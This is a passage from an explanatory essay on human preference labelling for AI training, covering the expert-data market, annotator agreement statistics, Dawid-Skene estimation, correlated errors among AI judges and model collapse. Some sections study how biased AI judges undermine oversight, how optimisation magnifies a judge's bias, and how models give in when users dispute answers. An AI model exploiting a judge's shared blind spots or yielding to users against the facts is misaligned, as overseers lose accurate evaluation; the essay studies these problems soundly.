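Some of the money is also going into software. Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes simulated office programs, betting that agents will learn more from practising whole jobs than from having people compare their answers. In a simulation, an agent can make thousands of attempts with no labeller present. This counts against the idea that training needs a steady flow of human labels, but less against the need for people in general, because Mercor's experts write the criteria and the tasks, and a simulation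 is of little use without tasks.

### The size of the market

The best available figure for the market is Mercor's revenue, which The Information reported in July 2026. Model developers accounted for 91% of it, so they paid this one supplier roughly $560 million in six months. That is more than 1,100 times the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a typical small contract for comparisons.

Mercor's contractors may have earned about $100 an hour on average, but that is only a guess. (The rates of up to $400 that PYMNTS relayed are advertised maximums.) At that rate, the roughly $400 million that Mercor passed on to them bought four million hours of work, or about 4,000 people working full time for half a year. If they had spent all that time making comparisons at five minutes each, they would have produced 48 million labels. If they had written tasks that took ten hours each, including review, they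 would have produced 400,000. Revenue figures don't show which kind of work they did, and that matters more than the total for understanding what people are needed for.

Some of the revenue that Mercor gained after June 2025 may also be money that used to go to Scale AI, rather than growth in the market. That month, Meta bought 49% of Scale, then among the largest labelling companies, and Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere. Other developers had the same reason not to share their training plans with a company half-owned by a rival.

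Higher pay would also raise total spending on human data. A developer that replaces ten generalists with two attorneys might spend more and receive fewer hours of human judgement. Since other frontier training costs have been rising, spending on human data could grow even as its share of the budget falls.

Data vendors explain the growth by saying that models cannot improve without experts. They may be right, but they would have reason to say so even if they were wrong, since they need customers and investors to believe it. Developers' spending is better evidence, because a developer that could get the same result from its own model would save a great deal of money by doing so.

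### What spending proves

A purchase shows that the buyer expected the goods to be worth more than the price. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $10 billion, and believes that a $20 million set of expert-written tasks will raise this by half a percent, or $50 million. It should buy the tasks, even though the model would earn more than 99% as much without them. Developers could therefore be sensibly spending large amounts on something they could manage without.

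They may also be spending less sensibly than that. A company that can't yet tell which data will help has an incentive to buy several kinds, and one that sees its rivals buying may follow for fear of missing out. Both could happen without evidence that human data beats the alternative. To get that evidence, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, spending the budget for one on people and the same amount for the other on the best AI substitute, and compare the results. None of the disclosures above includes such a test.

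Developers pay people partly for skills the model doesn't have yet, such as drafting a particular kind of contract, and partly to learn how people want the model to behave. The need for expert skills should fade in any field where models overtake the experts. Developers might still need to learn what people want, because a model could be better than every lawyer at law and still have to find out how blunt its client wants it to be.

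The public evidence on spending is mostly about skills. OpenAI's one example is knowledge work. The Mercor project in ifeng's report dealt mainly with jobs like financial analysis, where a firm pays for competence, although it also included advertising copy, where taste matters a lot. A single rubric can draw on both skill and taste, and an invoice would not separate them. For example, a physician might use medical knowledge to award a point for saying that iron stores are depleted, then deduct one for a frightening tone because of a preference about how to treat a worried person.

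So the sums neither support nor refute the strong claim that people must keep supplying preferences, because cheap work can still be indispensable. The experts who graded the bacteriophage reports must have cost very little compared with training Mythos 5.2, yet Anthropic used their scores as part of the evidence for deciding whether the model had crossed its next threshold for biological risk. If a developer needed only a few thousand careful human labels to check whether its AI judges were working, those labels would barely affect a supplier's revenue.

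## In what sense do labellers establish ground truth?

Human labels can expose a faulty AI judge only if the labels are correct, and what makes a label correct depends on the question the labeller is answering. Suppose a developer wants to know three things about a reply to the ferritin question.

A labeller might have to judge whether a reply is correct to treat 9 nanograms per millilitre as equal to 9 micrograms per litre. The two are equal, and anyone can use arithmetic to show that a labeller who marks the conversion as an error is mistaken, just as a test run can show whether a program works. For facts like this, the ground truth is the result of the check, and a human label is a substitute for a check that nobody has run.

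The developer might also ask whether the reply names the most likely cause of this patient's low iron. A true answer exists, because the patient either is or isn't losing blood somewhere, but the conversation doesn't contain it. An endoscopy might reveal it in two months. Until then the developer uses physicians' opinions as ground truth because nothing better is available, though the physicians could all agree and still be wrong.

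Finally, the developer might ask whether the reply is too blunt for a worried person. If worried people find it too blunt, no further fact could prove them wrong, because their judgement is what the developer is measuring. An expert therefore can't correct their preference the way a physician can correct a diagnosis. The label can still be bad, though, if the labeller clicked the wrong button or is nothing like the people who will read the reply.

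One comparison can mix all of these. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant. The researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Those labels accurately recorded what the workers liked, but they were wrong as ground truth about honesty, as the workers would have found by opening the links.

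### How a set of labels is made

The developer begins with guidelines, which define the terms, rank the criteria and settle awkward cases. Lambert describes the documents that buyers and suppliers agree on as intricate and full of corner cases. InstructGPT's guidelines even warned labellers not to assume that "football" means American football.

Candidates then take a qualification test. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank answers, compared the results with their own labels, and looked for roughly 75% agreement. They also graded sample answers that the candidates wrote. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) required task writers to have at least four years' experience in the occupation (the average was 14). Task writers then went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

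Once work starts, the supplier can include items whose answers it already knows and look for labellers who get them wrong. This catches carelessness well when the items are arithmetic problems, but when they are matters of taste, it measures how closely the labeller agrees with whoever wrote the answers.

Several people may then label the same item, which takes a lot of time. GDPval's graders compared pieces of work such as slide decks and legal documents, and each comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks, three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, testing one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of one person's working time. That much work makes it easier to understand why InstructGPT relied on a single label for most comparisons.

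If the labels conflict, the developer can take a vote or bring in an adjudicator. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used an adjudicator when it tested graders of medical answers. Three senior physicians judged each criterion without seeing one another's verdicts. The paper scored each physician against the verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed.

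When labellers disagree, the finished dataset may still show a single label with no trace of the dispute. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) object to a common practice in education research, where labellers discuss their differences until agreement passes some threshold. They give the example of a tutor's hint that one experienced teacher codes as good support and another as giving away the answer. Both readings are defensible, and forcing the teachers to settle on one removes that information from the data.

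### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is easy to compute but can flatter the labellers, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two labellers agree on 80% of items, and each picks A 70% of the time. If they were choosing at random in those proportions, both would pick A on 49% of items and both would pick B on 9%, so they would agree on 58% by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

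κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 if each labeller picks A half the time. If each picks A 90% of the time, they never both pick B on the same item, and kappa is −0.11 because random choices in those proportions would agree on 82% of items.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also works with rating scales and missing labels. For ratings, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than between the raters.

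Thomas and colleagues find that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8, and argue against treating any of them as a pass mark. In one set of classroom videos, observers' raw agreement often exceeded 90%, but their kappas were still low because they marked the same events as starting at slightly different moments. Observers can also agree closely while using a poor definition, which is harder to notice. If they all define an engaged pupil as one who raises a hand, they will agree almost perfectly, but they will all miss the quiet pupil who is paying close attention.

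### What the rates have been

| Labellers | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's screened contractors, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | Which answer is better | 73% |
| InstructGPT's unscreened contractors, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | Which answer is better | 77% |
| Anthropic researchers against crowdworkers, 2022 (Bai and colleagues) | Which answer is better | 63% |
| Professionals, 2025 (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Which piece of work is better | 71% |

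Guessing would produce about 50% agreement on comparisons between two answers in random order, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.46, and 63% to only 0.26.

Hiring experts has not eliminated disagreement among labellers, or obviously reduced it. GDPval's professionals agreed about as often as contractors had three years earlier. Their task was harder, since they were comparing whole work products that might each be better in some respects, so the similar rate of agreement doesn't show that experts are no more reliable than anyone else.

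Changing the question can raise agreement among labellers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on 62% of comparisons when asked for one overall preference, but on 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety when they judged the two separately. To give a single verdict on a helpful but risky answer, a labeller has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people weigh them differently.

A detailed rubric takes this much further. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of professional work involving drawings, scans and charts, three experts graded each of 50 deliverables against pass/fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time. The agreement comes largely from the criteria, each of which states the expected value, tolerance or property. Trivial items don't explain it, since the researchers had selected the more heavily weighted criteria and trimmed some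 easy passes. Checking whether a spreadsheet contains a particular total requires little judgement, because another expert had already exercised that judgement during the three to eight hours spent assembling the task, solving it and deciding what the rubric should require.

Experts disagree again when they have to make those decisions themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics independently. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and the typical gap between two graders' rubrics was 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. So the 99.8% shows that experts can apply a standard consistently once someone has chosen it, but they might not have chosen the same one themselves.

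### Mistakes or tastes?

An agreement rate doesn't reveal why people disagree. Take InstructGPT's 73%, and suppose that every pair has one right answer, which each labeller finds with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

and p is about 0.84. Extra labels are then well worth buying. A majority of three labellers would be right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%.

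Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but for every pair of answers, 84% of people prefer one and 16% prefer the other. By the same formula, two labellers picked at random again agree 73% of the time. A majority vote would still find the more popular answer, but there would be no errors for it to correct.

Showing labellers the same pairs again a month later can help tell whether their disagreements are slips or differences in taste. If they are slips, labellers will agree with their own earlier choices only 73% of the time, but if they are differences in taste, labellers will mostly repeat their choices. Real data surely contains both, and a developer that buys one label per pair cannot work out the proportions.

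### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If the questions have factual answers, a developer can estimate each labeller's accuracy without knowing any of those answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979 as a way to combine several clinicians' assessments of the same patient.

A simple case shows why it works. Ana, Ben and Chloe each mark 1,000 maths solutions as right or wrong. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ana and Chloe on 58%, and Ben and Chloe on 56%. Chloe looks like the weakest marker, and the numbers give the size of the gap. Let each labeller's skill be twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If their errors are independent, and each is as likely to fail a right solution as to pass a wrong one, then twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their skills:

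Ana × Ben = 0.48

Ana × Chloe = 0.16

Ben × Chloe = 0.12

The solution is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which means that Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Chloe 60%. (Reversing all three signs also solves the equations, so the method has to assume that labellers generally do better than guessing.)

The full Dawid-Skene method allows for gaps in the data, more than two possible answers, and labellers who make one kind of mistake more than another, such as a lenient marker who passes bad solutions but seldom fails good ones. It usually starts from the majority vote on each item and then alternates between two steps:

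1. Treat the current answers as correct, and estimate each labeller's error rates from them.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the reliable labellers.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. Suppose Ana marks a solution right while Ben and Chloe mark it wrong. If right and wrong solutions are equally common, the odds that it is right are 9 to 6, a probability of 60%, even though a majority vote would mark it wrong.

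The method assumes that labellers make errors independently. If Ben and Chloe learned the same false rule at school, they will agree on wrong answers, and the calculation will overestimate their reliability and underestimate Ana's. The same problem arises with errors that nearly everyone shares, such as a weakness for flattery. The method also assumes that each item has one true answer. If applied to preferences, it would treat a person with unusual tastes as an unreliable labeller and give their labels less weight.

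### When an AI judge agrees as well as a person

Researchers also use these statistics to compare AI judges with people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models react when a user disputes an answer. They had an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, classify each reaction in four ways, including whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. On that question, the judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52 over 320 responses. A second expert, who labelled 100 of the same responses, had a kappa of 0.54 with the first.

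After allowing for chance, the judge and the second expert disagreed with the first expert about equally often. This doesn't show that the judge was as good as the second expert, because they might have disagreed with the first about quite different responses. With only 100 items, the human figure could also be off by more than 0.1 in either direction.

Another result from the same study suggests that the judge was in fact worse on this question. The two experts agreed on 69 of their 100 shared responses. Those 69 should have been the clearest, but the judge gave the experts' label on only 31 of them (44.9%). Even if it agreed with the first expert on all of the other 31 responses, it matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100, while the second expert did so on 69. The overall kappas were nearly equal because the judge did better on the 220 responses that the second expert never saw.

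The judge mostly had trouble with differences of degree. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the categories into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. On the other three classifications, it matched them 84 to 96% of the time. A developer could reasonably use the judge to count how often models give in to users, but not to measure how far they soften a claim. Formal tests for whether a judge can replace a labeller require more than two similar kappas.

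### Experts who disagree on principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages from people in distress. They used a shared rubric, after practising together and discussing their differences for 90 minutes. They rated eight qualities on five-point scales, and the single-rater ICC, a measure of agreement between raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By comparison, three people marking Linux exam answers in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reached 0.949 on the same statistic.

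The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a reply conveys the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. Interviews revealed that the two were applying different standards. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

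If one psychiatrist scores a reply 2 and another scores it 4, the average of 3 matches neither view. A reward model trained on these averages would learn a standard that nobody holds. Jafari and colleagues also found that disagreement was highest on replies about hallucinations and suicide and lowest on replies about ADHD, so the labels were least reliable where a bad answer could do the most harm.

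These ICCs probably somewhat understate how well raters would agree in training. Jafari and colleagues used a version of the statistic that counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently harsher than another. When raters compare two answers, constant harshness cancels out because it lowers both equally. That is a good argument for collecting comparisons, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreement on the boundaries scale. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 has no preference between most pairs on that quality, whereas the colleague does.

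More raters would produce steadier averages. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, counselling experts had single-rater ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of five scales, while averages of eight to ten experts' ratings had ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84, though the paper treats these higher figures as rough descriptions. A steady average is useful if the experts are all estimating the same thing. If they hold different views of what an AI should do, a larger panel gives a more precise measurement of the mix of views on the panel.

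The disagreement is therefore worth keeping. A developer could respond to it by splitting the question in two, or by writing a rule about disclaimers and taking responsibility for it. A model could also learn from the disagreement that competent people differ on this point.

### Differences between groups

The choice of panel matters even more if opinions differ between groups. PRISM, the public dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president, contains the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries as they talked to 21 language models. The ranking of the models changed with the participants' region. Some of that may reflect what people asked about, since they largely chose their own topics, but developers recruiting in different regions could still pick different models as the best. Jafari and colleagues cite a similar finding from DICES, a dataset of safety ratings,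 in which demographic factors systematically predicted who disagreed with whom.

InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say the labellers were not representative of the people who would use the model.

Majority voting hides disagreement between labellers. Suppose eight of ten labellers always prefer brief medical answers and the other two always prefer full explanations. If the developer keeps only the majority vote on each of 1,000 pairs, the dataset contains 1,000 wins for brevity and no dissent. A reward model trained on it will keep widening the gap between its scores for brief and full answers. If the developer keeps all 10,000 individual labels instead, the gap settles at about 1.4 points, and the model correctly predicts an 80–20 split.

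Even with those 10,000 labels, a developer who has no record of who gave which label can't tell whether the same two people are outvoted every time or ten people are each outvoted occasionally. The first situation is arguably less fair, and it is also easier to fix, because the model could ask users how much detail they want.

Researchers have proposed several ways to use the missing information. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses "jury learning", which models each labeller separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportion. Another method gives priority in training to whichever group the model currently serves worst. Both methods require somebody to decide which groups count, and that decision can't be derived from the labels or the statistics.

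### Who sets the standard?

On one view, the people who write the guidelines establish ground truth, and labellers only apply them. InstructGPT fits this description well. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model was aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers". Coyne calls this arrangement "extension": labellers extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them at any time.

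*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support their users' control over their own decisions. Although 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses for it, the paper states that crowdworkers are "not a source of ground truth" on how an assistant should behave. When the crowdworkers and the AI judge disagreed, the researchers tended to side with the judge.

Bai and colleagues did nearly the opposite. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classes this as using labellers as evidence, because their judgements could give the designers a reason to change their minds. The approach also gave a few people a great deal of influence. When the researchers reviewed their workforce, about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data.

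Coyne also describes how labellers could have authority because they represent the public, somewhat like a jury or a small legislature. They would need to be a random or representative sample, and the developer would have to accept verdicts it disliked. Testing them against the developer's own answers would defeat the purpose. Requiring high agreement would too, because people who represent a divided public should be expected to disagree.

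The evidence partly supports the guideline writers' claim. Their influence is greatest when the instructions are specific, as the near-unanimous grading in MKA shows. They also choose the question, which shifted agreement by several points in Safe RLHF. But even with a detailed rubric and a calibration session, one of the psychiatrists applied a rule about disclaimers that a colleague didn't share. Where the guidelines don't cover a case, labellers apply their own standards, and usually nobody records them. Ouyang and colleagues said in 2022 that the exact effect of different instructions needed more study. A direct test would vary the guidelines and the labellers separately and compare how many labels each change alters.

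The answer affects who is responsible for the model's behaviour. Coyne warns that a company can present its model as reflecting the views of independent people while choosing who they are, what they are asked and which answers count. If users object to how the model behaves, the company can blame its labellers, who may only have been following its instructions.

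## Why would human labels be needed to anchor a model's behaviour?

A company that chooses the standard for its model could write the standard down and have an AI judge apply it, without hiring any labellers. The main argument against relying on this is that training needs an anchor, a source of correction that stays put while the model changes. It has four premises:

1. Training aims at a model that behaves as people want, or at least in ways they would accept.
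2. Nobody can state that aim as a formula.
3. A model that judges answers makes some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.
4. Optimisation magnifies mistakes that all point the same way.

If all of these are true, a model trained only on model judgements will move away from what people want even as its scores keep rising. Some of the training signal therefore has to come from outside the model.

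Unit tests and blood tests are also sources outside the model, so the argument supports human labels only where people are the best outside source available.

### Does the aim depend on people?

Human labels are needed to anchor only part of a model's behaviour. In the ferritin answer, for example, they are needed for the tone, the amount of detail, and how the reply weighs honesty against reassurance, but a calculation can anchor the unit conversion.

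Even there, what people want can change, partly because of the models. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift users' opinions on the topic they are writing about. Similarly, people who read enough long, hedged replies about blood tests might come to expect them. A comparison records the labeller's current preferences, including any acquired from earlier models, and can't show what the same person would have preferred without those models.

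### Does it matter that there is no formula?

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that many kinds of training have no reliable reward function, and that scoring open-ended text with a single number is inherently subjective. That seems right, but people instruct one another without formulas. A hospital can tell a new doctor to explain the result without guessing at the cause or frightening the patient, and a language model can read the same instruction.

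Without a formula, a simple program therefore cannot be the judge, but a model with a constitution still could be. This will work if the model applies the constitution roughly as people would, which depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes.

### Do models share their mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, but some agreement above that is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would converge on them too. The more telling result is that accurate models shared their wrong answers more often than weak ones did, even when they came from different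 companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge model overrated models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

The bias can favour models related to the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked models to mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

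Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs with reference labels. The judges were right 91 to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the paper estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as

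n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

which here gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding the second and third judges therefore provided less than half a judge's worth of new evidence.

Errors in the reference labels could account for much of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three good judges would all appear to fail on those pairs, and the correlation between their errors would be about 0.48 even if the rest of their errors were independent. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the judges were only 71% accurate and the correlation was 0.60. Label errors could explain that too, but only if about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

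A weaker judge can help if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones. The two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The argument for using judges that make different mistakes also applies to people, who could be less accurate than the model and still catch errors that it can't, but it supports using a different model too.

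### Noise and bias

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his textbook, Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while the reverse is true of AI preference data. Noise means errors that vary unpredictably from one label to the next, and bias means errors that go the same way every time.

Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the developer adds labellers. An AI judge that is right 90% of the time but always errs on the same 10% of cases stays at 90%, however often the developer asks it.

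| Votes per case | Independent labellers | Labellers who share a misconception | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 90% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 15 | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% | 90% |

Nine independent labellers together match the judge, and fifteen outperform it. But Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more, while an AI one costs less than a cent.

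The column for labellers who share a misconception shows how much the benefit of extra votes depends on labellers making independent errors. These labellers are also right 70% of the time on most cases, but on one case in ten they share a false belief and are right only 30% of the time. Extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong on those cases, so its overall accuracy can never exceed 90%. On this measure, even an unlimited number of such labellers is no better than the AI judge.

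*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

Developers rarely buy fifteen labels for one pair. Instead, the reward model averages across many similar pairs. If labellers make random mistakes and are right 70% of the time, the gap between the two answers' scores settles at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is too small but favours the right answer. Where the judge always errs, every label favours the wrong answer, so training keeps widening the gap in that answer's favour.

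Lambert presents his rule as practical experience, and the evidence for it is suggestive. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI judges with human raters on several kinds of text. They measured agreement on whole dialogues using a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement was 0.29 between a human rater and the other human raters, 0.35 between the AI judges and the combined human rating, and 0.61 among the AI judges.

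This pattern could come from consistent judges with a shared bias or from accurate judges measured against noisy human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that most of the judges gave lower ratings than people did on six of seven datasets. That looks like bias, though they note that the human raters may have been following unwritten conventions.

Human labels are also "low-bias" partly by definition, since a fair sample of a group can't be systematically wrong about what the group prefers. Such a sample can still be systematically wrong about facts, and Anthropic's crowdworkers were a biased guide to honesty because they tended to favour responses with broken links.

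### What optimisation does to a bias

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces several outputs, someone picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Midjourney users do something like this when they choose one of four images to enlarge, and a public dataset records their choices. With many options, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r), where r is its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a drift penalty of β = 1/t.

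Suppose a judge overrates replies that open with reassurance by 0.2 points. After one round, such a reply has gained 22% relative to an equally good one. After 30 rounds, it has gained a factor of exp(6), or about 400. If the error had the same size but a random sign in each round, it would typically amount to a factor of about 3.

So the premise about optimisation holds, but the need for an anchor depends on how hard the developer intends to optimise. Over one or two rounds the bias makes little difference, and a developer that stops early can tolerate it. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern, with quality rising before it fell.

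### What happens when models train on their own output

People often cite model collapse as proof that AI needs human input. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original text less well. Given a passage about medieval church building, the fifth-generation model continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

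When a model is trained on text written by an earlier model, rare material disappears first. If one page in 1,000 about low ferritin mentions coeliac disease, and a model writes 1,000 pages on the subject for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, even if the model has learned the proportions perfectly. In that case, the successor cannot learn the connection from that data.

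The experiment was harsher than normal practice. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of models with up to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when they were added to them. Earlier researchers had shown that a simple linear model's error keeps growing with every round of replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that argument to prove that the error stays below a fixed bound when the data accumulates.

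Those original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The later models needed a fixed dataset to stay in their training mix, but people didn't have to write it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that learn from one another, similarly finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, provided the data comes from stable sources.

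Researchers disagree about whether keeping old data solves the problem. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than training on real data alone, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to an increase without limit. They argue that the catastrophic versions are avoidable because developers don't delete their old data before training a new model, but they take the loss of rare material seriously.

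Filtering a model's output before training on it also helps. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse in a mathematical task and in news summarisation. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier discarded the bad images, the generator's digits came to look much like those of a generator trained on 60,000 real examples, but without the verifier they degenerated.

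The verifier can be a person or a better model. In Yi and colleagues' mathematical analysis of linear regression, the retrained model converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not where. If the verifier is biased, the early gains can stall or reverse.

### When people do the selecting

Replacing a biased verifier with people can still narrow a model's outputs. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop, selection pushes the average reward towards its maximum, but the outputs become less varied until only those with the highest reward remain. If eight in ten people prefer short medical answers, enough rounds of selection will eliminate the long ones. Mixing in real data at every round limits this loss of variety.

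Wei and colleagues also consider that people's tastes may move towards whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on selected outputs, the system can get stuck on an output that had an early advantage and that users have come to like. If every round includes enough fixed reference data, the system ends up in the same place wherever it started. Their experiments used image generators and GPT-2, so the size of the effect in a modern assistant is unknown.

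Human selection can backfire when models train partly on each other's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two such models, each with its own users. Increasing human selection for one model sometimes made it fit its own users' preferences less well, because the change affected the other model's output, which the first model then trained on.

In all these loops, things can still go wrong even though people keep choosing, so human choices alone are not enough to anchor a model's behaviour. Something also has to stay fixed, such as the reference data, the instructions to labellers, or a set of old cases that the developer retests.

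These results apply only partly to comparisons. Collapse happens because a model imitates a finite sample of text and loses whatever the sample leaves out. A comparison gives the model no new text to imitate, only a judgement on two existing answers. A developer can also get real text from the pretraining data it already has, without paying labellers. The work on verifiers and selection is more relevant, since labellers also choose between outputs. It shows that the selector's biases shape the model, but not that the selector has to be human.

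### The objection from pretraining

A model may already have learned the human judgement it needs from its pretraining text, which includes film reviews, court rulings, advice columns and complaints about doctors who frightened their patients. Dung and Mai share the view in *LIMA* that later training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. If that also applies to knowledge of what people want, a few written principles might be enough to make the model use it.

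InstructGPT's labels must have worked largely by pointing to things the model had already learned, because they held too little information for a full account of human preferences. The labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Even if they had ranked nine answers every time, each ranking could carry at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits, of information. The total would be about 76 kilobytes, roughly the size of a plain text file of 13,000 words. A well-written constitution might point to what the model had learned just as well.

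The objection also weakens the idea that an AI judge offers only the model's own opinion. When the judge rates a reply as too blunt for a worried person, it draws on what millions of people have written about bluntness and worry, so in that sense the model already contains the outside signal.

But the written record is an uneven sample of what people want. It over-represents people who write a lot, and it contains far more about how patients react to doctors than about how they react to AI models. It also ends when the developer stopped collecting text.

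Principles leave room for error too. "Be honest" and "don't alarm people" conflict in the ferritin reply, and the model has to decide how much weight to give each. If it gives slightly too much weight to reassurance in every comparison, optimisation will magnify the error. The developer could correct this by adding a sentence to the principles, but only after someone notices it.

Even if the objection is right and a few pages of written principles could replace a very large number of labels, the people writing those principles would still be giving human feedback, because they supply the grading criteria. The objection is much stronger against the need for millions of comparisons than against the need for a few thousand that reveal where the model misreads its instructions.

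### What would decide between them

To test whether human labels are needed, researchers could train two copies of the same base model using the same prompts and answers, one on human comparisons and the other on comparisons by an AI judge with a constitution. They would then gradually relax the drift penalty and ask a fresh panel of people to assess both models at each stage. Simply training a model without human labels and finding that it works well would not show that the labels are unnecessary, because a biased judge can produce good results until optimisation goes too far.

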